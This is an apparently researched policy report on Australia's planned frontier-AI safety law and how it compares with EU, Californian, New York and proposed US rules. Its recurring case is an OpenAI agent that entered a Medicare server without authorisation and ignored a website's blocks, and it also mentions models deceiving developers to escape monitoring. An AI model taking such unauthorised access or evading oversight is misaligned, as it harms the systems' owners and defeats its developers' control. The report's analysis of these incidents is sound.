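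Australian competition law offers a middle course. Its maximum penalty is a fixed sum or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is larger. If a court can't work out the benefit, the maximum is the larger of the fixed sum and 30 per cent of the company's Australian turnover over the period of the breach. The fixed sum recently rose to A$100 million, according to Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*. On the same 2 per cent assumption, 30 per cent of a year's Australian turnover would be about A$330 million for OpenAI. That is three times the duty of care maximum, and it would grow with the company's sales.

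Doubling the chance of a penalty deters a company as much as doubling the penalty, and is less likely to drive the company out of the country. Biometric Update quotes the government as saying that high penalties under the duty of care would apply only to "egregious or systemic non-compliance". If the AI regulator took the same line, a company might expect to get away with one late report. To make penalties more likely, the regulator would need engineers who can read a training log, and the government has not yet said how many it will fund.

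## Could a company face criminal charges for what its AI agent does?

A company could face charges under present law, but a prosecutor would have to tie the agent's act to the company's intention or knowledge. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI had either in the Medicare case. The government is therefore considering an offence based on the precautions a developer took. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the proposed offence as a world first.

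### What the computer offences require

The main federal hacking offences are in Part 10.7 of the Criminal Code. Parliament added that part through the *Cybercrime Act 2001*. The table summarises four of the offences, drawing on Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 477.1 Criminal Code Act 1995*, Potts Lawyers' *Unauthorised Modification Of Data To Cause Impairment* and the Parliament of Australia.

| Section | Act | State of mind | Fit with the June breach |
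|---|---|---|---|
| 477.1 | Unauthorised access, modification or impairment | Knowing it is unauthorised and intending a serious offence | Poor: no sign of a further crime |
| 477.2 | Unauthorised modification of data | Knowing it is unauthorised and being reckless about impairing data | Poor: the agent's test file was probably harmless |
| 477.3 | Unauthorised impairment of electronic communication | Knowing it is unauthorised | None: no sign of disrupted traffic |
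| 478.1 | Unauthorised access to restricted data, or modification of it | Intending the access or modification and knowing it is unauthorised | Closest |

Under section 478.1, a prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. a person caused access to data or a change to it;
2. an access control system, such as a password, restricted the data;
3. the person was not entitled to cause the access or change;
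4. the person intended to cause it;
5. the person knew it was unauthorised.

The agent cannot be the "person", because the law does not treat software as one. Rex Patrick, a former senator, wrote in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* (2026) that bots "can't go to jail". But the employees who started the run are people, and under the Code a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. Launching an agent with a live internet connection might well be enough.

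The next two elements are also arguable. Ordinary visitors could not open the server's program files, so the files were probably restricted. A defence lawyer might argue that a server that runs a stranger's commands does little to restrict access. OpenAI accepts that the access was unauthorised.

The case fails on the last two. OpenAI's staff wanted the agent to read websites, but there is no evidence that they wanted it to read these files or knew it was doing so. Learning about the breach in August does not count, because intention and knowledge must exist at the time of the act. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". He thought intention or knowledge would be very difficult to prove when an agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee.

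That defence may get weaker as developers learn more. Under the Code, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Suppose a company knows that a tiny share of its agents' runs end in break-ins, and it launches a billion more runs without changing anything. A prosecutor could argue that the company was aware more break-ins would happen, and the company would reply that it could not have known about any particular one. Australian courts do not appear to have decided a case like this.

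Even a conviction might not harm a company much. The maximum fine for a company under section 478.1 is A$218,400, which is about what OpenAI takes in as revenue every two minutes. The section sets a maximum of two years in prison, which federal sentencing law converts into a fine of up to 600 penalty units for a company.

### When is a company at fault?

A company has no mind of its own, so Part 2.5 of the Code sets out how to attribute an employee's acts, and the state of mind an offence requires, to the company. The company is responsible for what an "employee, agent or officer" does within the scope of their job or authority. "Agent" here means a person or firm that acts for someone else, so it does not cover AI agents.

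For an offence that requires intention or knowledge, the prosecutor must also show that the company authorised or permitted the offence, even if only by implication. There are four ways to do this:

- the board committed or permitted it;
- a senior manager committed or permitted it, unless the company proves that it took proper care to prevent this;
- the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question;
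- the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey that law.

Corporate culture includes the policies and practices of the part of the company where the conduct happened, so a prosecutor could focus on OpenAI's training and evaluation teams. The best evidence would be the warning one team had in late May and the Medicare agent's missing safeguards. A prosecutor could argue that people at OpenAI had come to tolerate agents accessing things they should not.

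I would not expect that argument to succeed on the public evidence.

ignored

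## How does the plan compare with laws in Europe and the United States?

Most of the duties Australia has announced already exist in some form abroad. The European Union and California regulate frontier AI companies now, New York will do so from January 2027, and a bill in the US Congress would go further than any of them. Australia could still require more on outside evaluation and on reporting misaligned behaviour, but that depends on a bill the government has not yet published.

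### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models that fall below this threshold. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

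These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that break them. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act concerned the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. The code sets reporting deadlines and requires outside evaluators, but a company can go without the evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified.

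### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training calculations, ten times the EU's, so the EU's law would cover a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations but California's would not.

Developers above California's threshold that also have more than US$500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. Every three months, these companies must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report such risks.

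New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The main differences are that New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline, sets a higher fine for repeat violations and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee AI developers.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on promises so far. On 29 September 2026, five days after Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach, President Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

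The accord's standards include independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The June problem, in which an AI agent got into a Medicare server, is a good example of unintended access, so on paper the accord addresses it more directly than some of the laws do.

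The US accord is only a promise. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding". On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they face no penalty for missing the deadline. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

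### The FRONTIER Act

A bill called the FRONTIER Act would put much of this into federal law. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and they introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would have to report incidents and publish a report with each new model.
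- **Large frontier developers** also had more than US$50 million in revenue and spent at least US$1 billion on AI development over three years. They would need a published safety framework and an annual outside audit of whether they follow it.
- **Very large frontier developers** had more than US$5 billion in revenue and spent at least US$10 billion. They would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough, with a report at least every six months.

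An auditor who checks only compliance could pass a company that follows a weak framework. The verifier is meant to catch that problem, and the bill would give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

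The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This is a weakness because, as training gets more efficient, a dangerous model may take fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and only Congress could then bring it under the law.

The bill has little time left, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported in November that Democrats were preparing their own bills on AI testing and liability for when they take control of Congress in January. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were also negotiating a draft with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe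 models.

### The rules side by side

The first table shows whom each measure binds and what they must publish.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who must comply | What they must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁵ calculations, or that the Commission names | Summary of training data; summaries of the safety framework and model reports where needed |
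| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶; more duties above US$500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; report with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ and US$500 million | Safety framework; report with each new model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six signatories | No legal duty |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Three tiers, starting at 10²⁶ | Framework; model reports; redacted audit |
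| Australia's plan | Announced; no bill | Developers of the "most technologically advanced" models | Safety and security framework |

The second covers reporting and enforcement. The EU's reporting deadlines and its rule on outside evaluation come from the code.

| Measure | Incident deadline | Outside evaluation | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Compulsory, with exceptions | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger |
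| California | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not compulsory | State attorney general | US$1 million per violation |
| New York | 72 hours | Not compulsory | State attorney general | US$1 million, then US$3 million for repeats |
| White House accord | No legal deadline | Auditor promised by 31 December | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Compulsory for the two larger tiers | US and state attorneys general | US$1 million per violation per day; US$10 million for defying an emergency order |
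| Australia's plan | "Rapid" | Compulsory, details unknown | New regulator | Not yet announced |

The maximum fines differ widely. OpenAI, with annual revenue of roughly US$40 billion, would face a maximum of about US$1.2 billion in the EU. California's maximum is US$1 million, which is 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The maximum under Australia's digital duty of care is about US$78.6 million, 79 times California's and roughly a fifteenth of the EU's. If Australia adopted the same maximum for AI, its fines would be much higher than any American state's but much lower than the EU's.

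### Would these rules have made OpenAI report the June breach?

California's SB 53 almost certainly would not have required a report about the Medicare agent. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, which for property means more than US$1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Nothing public suggests that the Medicare agent did that.

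The EU's code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 17 August at the latest, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. However, OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, or that the rules did not yet apply to a prototype it had not released in Europe.

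The **FRONTIER Act** comes closest. Under this bill, "loss of control" of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and the bill includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. But it does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers an agent that ignores a website's blocks while its developer can still switch it off.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia or the Australian government. Even a timely report would have gone to officials in Brussels, Sacramento or Washington. Those officials might have passed the information on, but Australia would have depended on their goodwill, and reports under the FRONTIER Act would be confidential.

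### What would be new to a company that already complies abroad?

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would need to do little extra work to publish a safety and security framework, because California already requires one. It might need to add a section on Australia and send the document to another office. The company would also be familiar with managing serious risks under EU rules, unless Australia defines "serious" to include harms well below a catastrophe. Keeping up with changing standards would not be new either, since the EU expects to update its code.

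The security duty would be partly new. Existing laws concentrate on protecting the model from thieves and intruders, while Albanese's promise of controls at every stage of development could cover protecting the outside world from the model, as was needed in June. The accord's signatories have already promised something similar, so an Australian law might mostly make that promise legally binding.

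A requirement for independent evaluation could mean more change for companies. California and New York do not require it, and the EU's code has exceptions. If Australia required independent evaluation of every frontier model, including prototypes, companies would have to give outsiders more access than any of these laws now guarantees. But the requirement would change little if Australia accepted any evaluation a company had already arranged for Europe.

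The largest addition could be in incident reporting. McGuirk reported that the standards would mandate rapid notification of incidents "such as 'misaligned behavior'" that conflicts with a developer's intentions. California's law mainly covers catastrophes. A company with nothing to report in California could therefore have dozens of cases to report in Australia, and would have to build a new system to find and sort them.

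Australia's plan would change more for a company below the American thresholds. California does not require a laboratory with US$400 million in revenue to publish a framework, but Australia might.

### Is the plan "world-leading"?

Albanese described the proposed standards as world-leading and said that "Australia is the first mover in this space", according to McGuirk. Australia was not first, since the EU's duties had applied for 15 months when he spoke and California's for ten. South Korea, whose economy is about the size of Australia's, has had an AI law in force since January 2026 that includes safety duties for developers of very large models. China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023.

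The government had made a similar claim about its AI framework in July. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) described that framework as addressing copyright, education, the workforce and energy. Few countries have tried to address all four together, so the claim was arguable for the whole package. It does not extend to the safety duties, which have obvious precedents.

The plan could still prove as strict as claimed. A law that covered internal prototypes, required reports of misaligned behaviour and compelled outside evaluation would be tougher in those respects than any law now in force in Europe or the United States. The failure-to-prevent offence might be the first of its kind, if the government goes ahead with it. But the announcement gives no threshold, deadline or maximum fine, so the plan can't yet be ranked ahead of laws that have all three, though "potentially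 among the strictest" would be a fair description.

### What can a mid-sized market add?

An Australian law could be useful in three ways, even though Australia is a small part of the AI market and larger governments already regulate the companies it wants to cover.

Australia's plan could ensure that Australian victims and officials hear about incidents that affect them, which foreign laws do not guarantee. It could also act as a backup to American law. The FRONTIER Act would stop American states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's, New York's and Illinois's laws as targets. Federal law would replace those duties, but if a later Congress weakened it, Australian law would remain in force.

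The third way is to influence what companies do everywhere. A developer can't secure a training run only for its Australian customers, so a rule about training would in practice protect people in every country. The EU's data protection law has had this effect, although the EU's market is far larger than Australia's.

One argument is that Australia should match foreign law, because each extra set of rules costs companies money and does little for the public. The American sponsors make the same argument about their own states. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that a uniform national standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". They are right that separate rules add paperwork. If New York requires a report within 72 hours and Australia requires one within 48, staff will spend time on two procedures during an emergency. California's law is a useful model because it lets the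 state accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of its own.

But matching foreign laws exactly would also copy their gaps. An exact copy of California's SB 53 would not have required a report in June. Australia could keep most of the savings by accepting foreign frameworks, test results and report forms wherever they exist, adopting the common 72-hour deadline, and adding only the requirements that are missing, such as reporting unauthorised access by an agent.

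The other reply is that companies may delay or withhold products, as they have done before. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months after launching it in most of the world, and Apple's AI features reached European iPhones several months late. Those delays were mostly due to data protection and competition law, so they are weak evidence about the effect of safety duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models in Europe under the AI Act.

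Australia has faced such threats itself. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news for Australian users in a dispute over paying publishers, and restored it about a week later after the government agreed to amend its bill. In November 2026 Google warned that an Australian internet safety bill could cut off under-18s from Gmail, according to a headline on the page of iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Such warnings may be sincere, but companies also commonly use them to bargain.

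A rough calculation suggests when a threat to leave would be credible. If Australia supplied 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, the company's Australian sales would be about US$800 million a year. If only Australia required a search of old runs on the scale of OpenAI's, at US$180 million a year, the company would need a profit margin of about 23 per cent on those sales, before that cost, to make staying worthwhile. Routine checks at US$18 million would require a margin of only about 2 per cent. If the EU or New York required the same work, Australia's rule would add almost nothing to the company's costs. Matching foreign rules would therefore also make companies less likely to leave.

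### How might Washington react?

The US government may object even if the companies do not. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology firms. Later that month, President Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American companies. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that "attack our incredible American Tech Companies" with digital taxes or regulation.

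Such threats can work on a mid-sized country. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Australia would be exposed on chips in particular, because the data centres it wants would depend heavily on American chips.

However, an AI safety law is easier to defend than a digital tax. It would raise little money unless companies broke it, and a computing or capability threshold would apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers. Trump has also endorsed an accord that asks for outside audits and controls on what AI systems can access, so American officials would find it awkward to call similar Australian requirements an attack. They would have a stronger complaint about a fine based on worldwide revenue, or an Australian order to stop a training run in Texas. Australia could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance with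 American officials on who acts first in an emergency.

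## Who supports the plan, who criticises it, and why?

Australia's unions welcomed the November plan on the day Albanese announced it. The independent senator David Pocock, the sharpest critic in Parliament of the government's approach to AI, wants stronger safeguards. People are far more divided over what else the bill will contain, because the government has put the safety duties in the same package as its rules on data centres and copyright.

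### Unions and AI companies

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union body, says unions had wanted legal protections and a regulator to enforce them since 2024. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, said in the 10 November media release *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* that the Medicare breach had shown Australia could not rely on the big AI companies to behave well. The breach is good evidence that a company can lose control of an agent and then report it late, but weaker evidence of bad faith, since OpenAI found the breach itself and disclosed it though the law didn't require it to.

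The ACTU also wants the protections to be a precondition for training frontier models in Australia. The government has proposed conditions on training but has not publicly committed to making companies wait for the Act. If the duties did not apply until 2028, a strict precondition would delay training projects by more than a year, unless ministers wrote equivalent terms into an agreement with each company.

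In October, before the plan existed, OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee on AI that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which is now part of the plan. This was easy for OpenAI to support because it had just promised to report such incidents anyway, and a law would put its rivals under the same duty. Both companies would have to do more to comply with independent evaluation. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, so they would find it awkward to oppose evaluation in principle, but they could still object to the choice of evaluator or how much access it gets.

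### Everyday harms

The ACTU welcomed the plan but listed problems that the six duties would not address. On the day of the announcement, Qantas said it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it accelerated its use of AI, and the ACTU pointed to earlier sackings at the banks NAB and ANZ and the design software company Canva. It wants workers' rights to cover employers' use of AI to cut jobs, intensify work or make jobs worse. The new regulator would have no say over any of this, because companies such as Qantas use AI but are not frontier AI companies.

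The same gap affects a job applicant whom software ranks last. The 2024 guardrails proposed a right to challenge such decisions, but the new plan leaves it out.

The government can answer that it is dealing with other harms through other laws. Parliament passed the digital duty of care in November. According to a Senate committee report, the bill covered risk assessments, tools that give users more control, age checks, and complaint and dispute processes. A narrow AI safety law would also let its regulator concentrate its few engineers on a handful of companies, and a short bill has a better chance of passing than one as broad as the 2024 guardrails.

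That answer is convincing for a chatbot that harms a child but not for the job applicant, because the duty of care applies to online services, and the framework for automated decisions that ministers promised in July would cover federal agencies, not private employers. The critics have therefore found a real gap, but it is a reason to pass a second law rather than to reject this one.

Workers may wait longest for safeguards. The parliamentary committee heard that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them, Dynamic Business reported. The committee made a mild recommendation that the government encourage employers to consult workers earlier and more genuinely before introducing AI tools.

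### Missing details and slow progress

Stark (2026), in *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible*, thought the plan was good on the whole but found little in it about how the government would carry it out. Stark, who reviews technology for the website Pickr, asked whether the plan was "mostly words and lacks teeth". Part of the worry is that a law can't make AI companies control their models when nobody yet knows how. Companies are struggling to do so, and some have started to keep models off the open internet.

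Parliament could avoid much of this problem by regulating precautions instead of results. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will never try to break into a website, but a developer can cut the agent off from the internet during training or inspect what it sends. Similarly, rules for chemical plants can require a wall around a storage tank to limit the damage if the tank leaks. The bill would have to name the precautions, which makes the missing details more important.

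The government can fairly say that it needs time to consult, because a badly drafted definition of an incident could overwhelm officials with trivial reports for years. But ministers could publish a proposed threshold, reporting deadline and maximum penalty while they consult, which would give people specific proposals to debate.

The government could also act sooner, without an Act of Parliament, by using its own contracts to require AI companies to report any unauthorised access to a government system within 72 hours. The contracts would bind only companies that sell to the government, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have reasons to want its business.

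### Investment and duplication

The argument that AI rules cost too much comes mainly from the earlier debate over the guardrails, when the Productivity Commission advised the government to adapt existing laws first. Someone could make the same argument against the November plan, because AI companies might invest elsewhere and a new regulator might duplicate the work of existing ones.

On investment, Albanese replies that companies need public consent as well as low costs. He said on 10 November that "social licence is absolutely critical", The Straits Times reported. Many Australians question the ethics of AI companies and the environmental effects of their data centres, and investors can also abandon a project that local people fight. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, added that companies should open themselves to outside scrutiny because AI "is not a technology that we can run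 away from".

OpenAI has a more concrete reason to stay, since it is involved in building a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. But a company that has committed to one data centre can still build the next one abroad. If the duties do deter investors, the effect will be hard to measure, because companies will never propose some projects.

The complaint about duplication is partly right. The eSafety Commissioner already deals with harmful online services, and ASD already receives reports of cyber incidents. However, no Australian body is responsible for checking how a developer contains a model in training, so the regulator's main work would duplicate little. A more likely problem is that the regulator, ASD, eSafety, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI will all want information from the same few companies. Letting companies file each report once, with ASD,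 would avoid much of that.

### The government's own security

A different criticism is that the government should fix its own systems before it regulates anyone else's. This criticism draws support from Services Australia's flawed server and its slow handling of OpenAI's email. In its October letter to Albanese, the parliamentary committee demanded both stronger safeguards for AI companies and an immediate review of the protections on the government's stores of data, according to Xinhua.

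Repairing a flaw in a server stops anyone from exploiting it, including criminals and foreign spies, whom the six duties would do little to stop. That is a strong reason to fund repairs. But each repair protects one system, while better monitoring at OpenAI might have protected many of the organisations its agents affected. The government might have to choose between repairs and a regulator mainly because of money, but a regulator for a handful of companies should cost far less than replacing old technology across dozens of agencies.

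### What the parliamentary committee recommended

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had a very broad remit. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, it included productivity, barriers to using AI, jobs and skills, copyright, national security, deepfakes, consumer protection and sovereign capability (a country's ability to build and run AI itself). The committee began work in late August and had delivered its final report by 24 November, six days before the deadline. It made more than 40 recommendations in that time, so it could hardly have examined each in depth.

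Two disputes arose before the inquiry finished. On 13 October, The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter to Albanese, and said one senator was worried about interference. The accusation was serious because the committee was meant to give independent advice, though the letter did criticise the government's data protection.

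The other dispute was over the committee's questioning of OpenAI. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that he was disappointed the committee had not pressed the company's Jason Kwon harder. When Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, Jonathon Duniam, a Liberal senator who helped to lead it, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied the tough questions, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026). Academics can suggest questions, but the committee was responsible for preparing for a witness as important as Kwon.

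The final report largely followed Albanese on regulation. According to Dynamic Business, the bodies the committee wants include an AI safety regulator, which the committee noted Albanese had already announced. The committee also proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to watch AI as it develops. In October, it had suggested that such a body could review new regulations quickly when needed.

A permanent committee could be useful if the Act leaves most of the detail to legislative instruments. Most members of Parliament would not have time to study each change before the deadline to disallow it, but a few members with some technical help could study the changes for them.

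Much of the committee's report was about expanding AI in Australia. Telecompaper says the committee supported data centres and frontier AI training, with national standards for their effects on energy and water, and wanted computing capacity reserved for domestic use. The committee also recommended help for small businesses, which had told it they want to use AI more but lack the money and capacity. Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* reports that several technology executives considered the recommendations a solid start if action follows. They were responding to the committee's report, so their comments don't show that industry supports the six duties.

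### Pocock's dissent

Pocock, who represents the Australian Capital Territory, wrote a 69-page dissent. The most detailed account of it is CPA's *Pocock*, published in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia. He said that the major parties were putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians and that their recommendations on issues that worry the public were too weak or missing. He also criticised "unrealistic promises of ‘leverage’", the idea that hosting AI companies would give Australia influence over them.

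His main demands concern data centres. He wants:

- a levy of 5 per cent on data centre revenue;
- a pause on all approvals until strict rules are in place;
- a ban on gas as a primary power source, and as little use of diesel generators as possible;
- genuine consultation with communities, and a continuing role for local councils;
- transitional arrangements so that the rules also reach data centres already built or under construction.

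Because the levy applies to revenue and not profit, a data centre that makes a 10 per cent profit on its sales would lose half of that profit. A pause until the rules are in place could last more than a year on the government's timetable. Either measure would probably discourage investors more than the six safety duties, which would cost a data centre nothing unless its owner also developed frontier models.

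Pocock's warning about leverage is harder to dismiss. Australia can set terms for a company that wants to build here, but a promise of later influence means little unless the law gives the regulator duties to enforce. That is a reason to settle the safety duties before the government approves the largest projects, which puts Pocock close to the ACTU's position on training.

### Copyright

Copyright could cause more trouble for the bill than AI safety. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that the committee had backed a new way to pay Australian artists for work used to train AI, while the music industry opposed any change to the law. The committee wanted payment to be easier to enforce, with penalties for companies that do not comply.

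Musicians oppose a plan to pay them, probably because Australian law already requires developers to get permission before copying songs in Australia for training. The songs' owners can therefore refuse or set a price. Depending on its design, a new payment scheme could replace that right to refuse with a right to a fee set by someone else.

Creators' existing right under Australian copyright law is also limited, because developers have trained their models mostly overseas, where that law generally does not apply. The committee complained in October that creators had received nothing for this training. Duniam said then that copyright holders "need to have control over how their material is used" and to be paid. If a scheme required artists to give up some control in return for payment from every company selling AI in Australia, many might be better off, but those with the most valuable songs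 could lose money.

Pocock sides with the music industry. He wants the government to enforce current law and help the two sides make licensing deals. He opposes any change to the law without full public consultation, economic modelling and the consent of most rights holders. He said Australia "must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands", meaning a place where companies go to escape stricter rules elsewhere.

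Copyright affects the safety duties because Albanese promised in July that the Australian Standards for AI would protect creators' work, though it has little to do with whether an AI agent breaks into a server. If a single bill covered both, a senator who liked the safety regulator but disliked the copyright changes would have to accept the whole bill, amend it or vote against it.

### What do Australians think?

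Surveys from before the breach found strong support for regulating AI. Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jessica Graham questioned 1,141 Australian adults in early 2024 for their *Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. About nine in ten supported a new government body to regulate AI, and roughly eight in ten agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain majorities this large. The wording of the question might explain some of the support, because people readily agree to a new safeguard when its cost isn't mentioned.

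For a larger study, Nicole Gillespie, Steve Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey about 1,000 people in each of 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. In Australia, 77 per cent thought AI regulation was necessary and only 30 per cent thought the existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Thirty per cent believed the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

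These answers are clearer evidence of support for regulation in general than for the November plan. Someone who tells a pollster that AI needs regulation might be thinking of deepfakes, scams or job interviews conducted by AI, and the six duties would do little about those. Many people who want a regulator could therefore be disappointed with the plan, even if the government wins support for creating one.

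Work is probably a large part of the worry. The payroll company ADP found that 44 per cent of Australian workers used AI several times a week, but only 13 per cent expected it to have a positive impact on their job responsibilities in the coming year. Dynamic Business, which quoted the research, did not give the sample size or the questions. Some of the other 87 per cent may have expected no change rather than harm, but the result suggests that using AI has not made many people optimistic about it.

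### Whose votes would the bill need?

The Senate has 76 members and a tied vote fails, so a bill needs 39 votes if all senators vote. A defection from the Greens after the 2025 election brought Labor to 29 senators. The Senate committee's November 2026 report on the digital duty of care listed Tammy Tyrrell, previously an independent, as a Labor senator, which makes 30. The table assumes that no other senator has changed party since mid-2025.

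| Party or group | Senators | Total with Labor's 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 27 | 57 |
| Greens | 10 | 40 |
| One Nation | 4 | 34 |
| Independents and parties with one senator | 5 | 35 |

Labor needs nine more votes to pass a bill in the Senate. Either the Coalition or the Greens could supply them alone. Without either, Labor would need One Nation's four senators and all five of the others, including Pocock and Fatima Payman, who forced the release of the government's emails about the breach. Those nine seem very unlikely to all agree on an AI bill.

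The Coalition looks like a plausible partner because its members worked with Labor on the committee and support a change to copyright law. But supporting the committee's general approach does not commit the Coalition to a particular fine or to a regulator with power over training runs overseas. It might ask for lighter duties or a longer transition in return for its votes.

The Greens would probably ask for more, since their senator David Shoebridge criticised the government in December 2025 for abandoning the guardrails. They might want rights for people affected by automated decisions, or some of Pocock's limits on data centres. Labor could accept a few of those demands without changing the six duties, though each addition would make the bill longer and give business more to oppose.

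Labor could make the package easier to pass by splitting it. It could pass the safety duties with the Greens and the copyright changes with the Coalition, so neither party could hold up one measure to get its way on the other. A single bill would let Labor trade concessions on data centres for votes on safety, but a dispute over music royalties could then block the safety regulator. The next federal election is due by 2028, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse.
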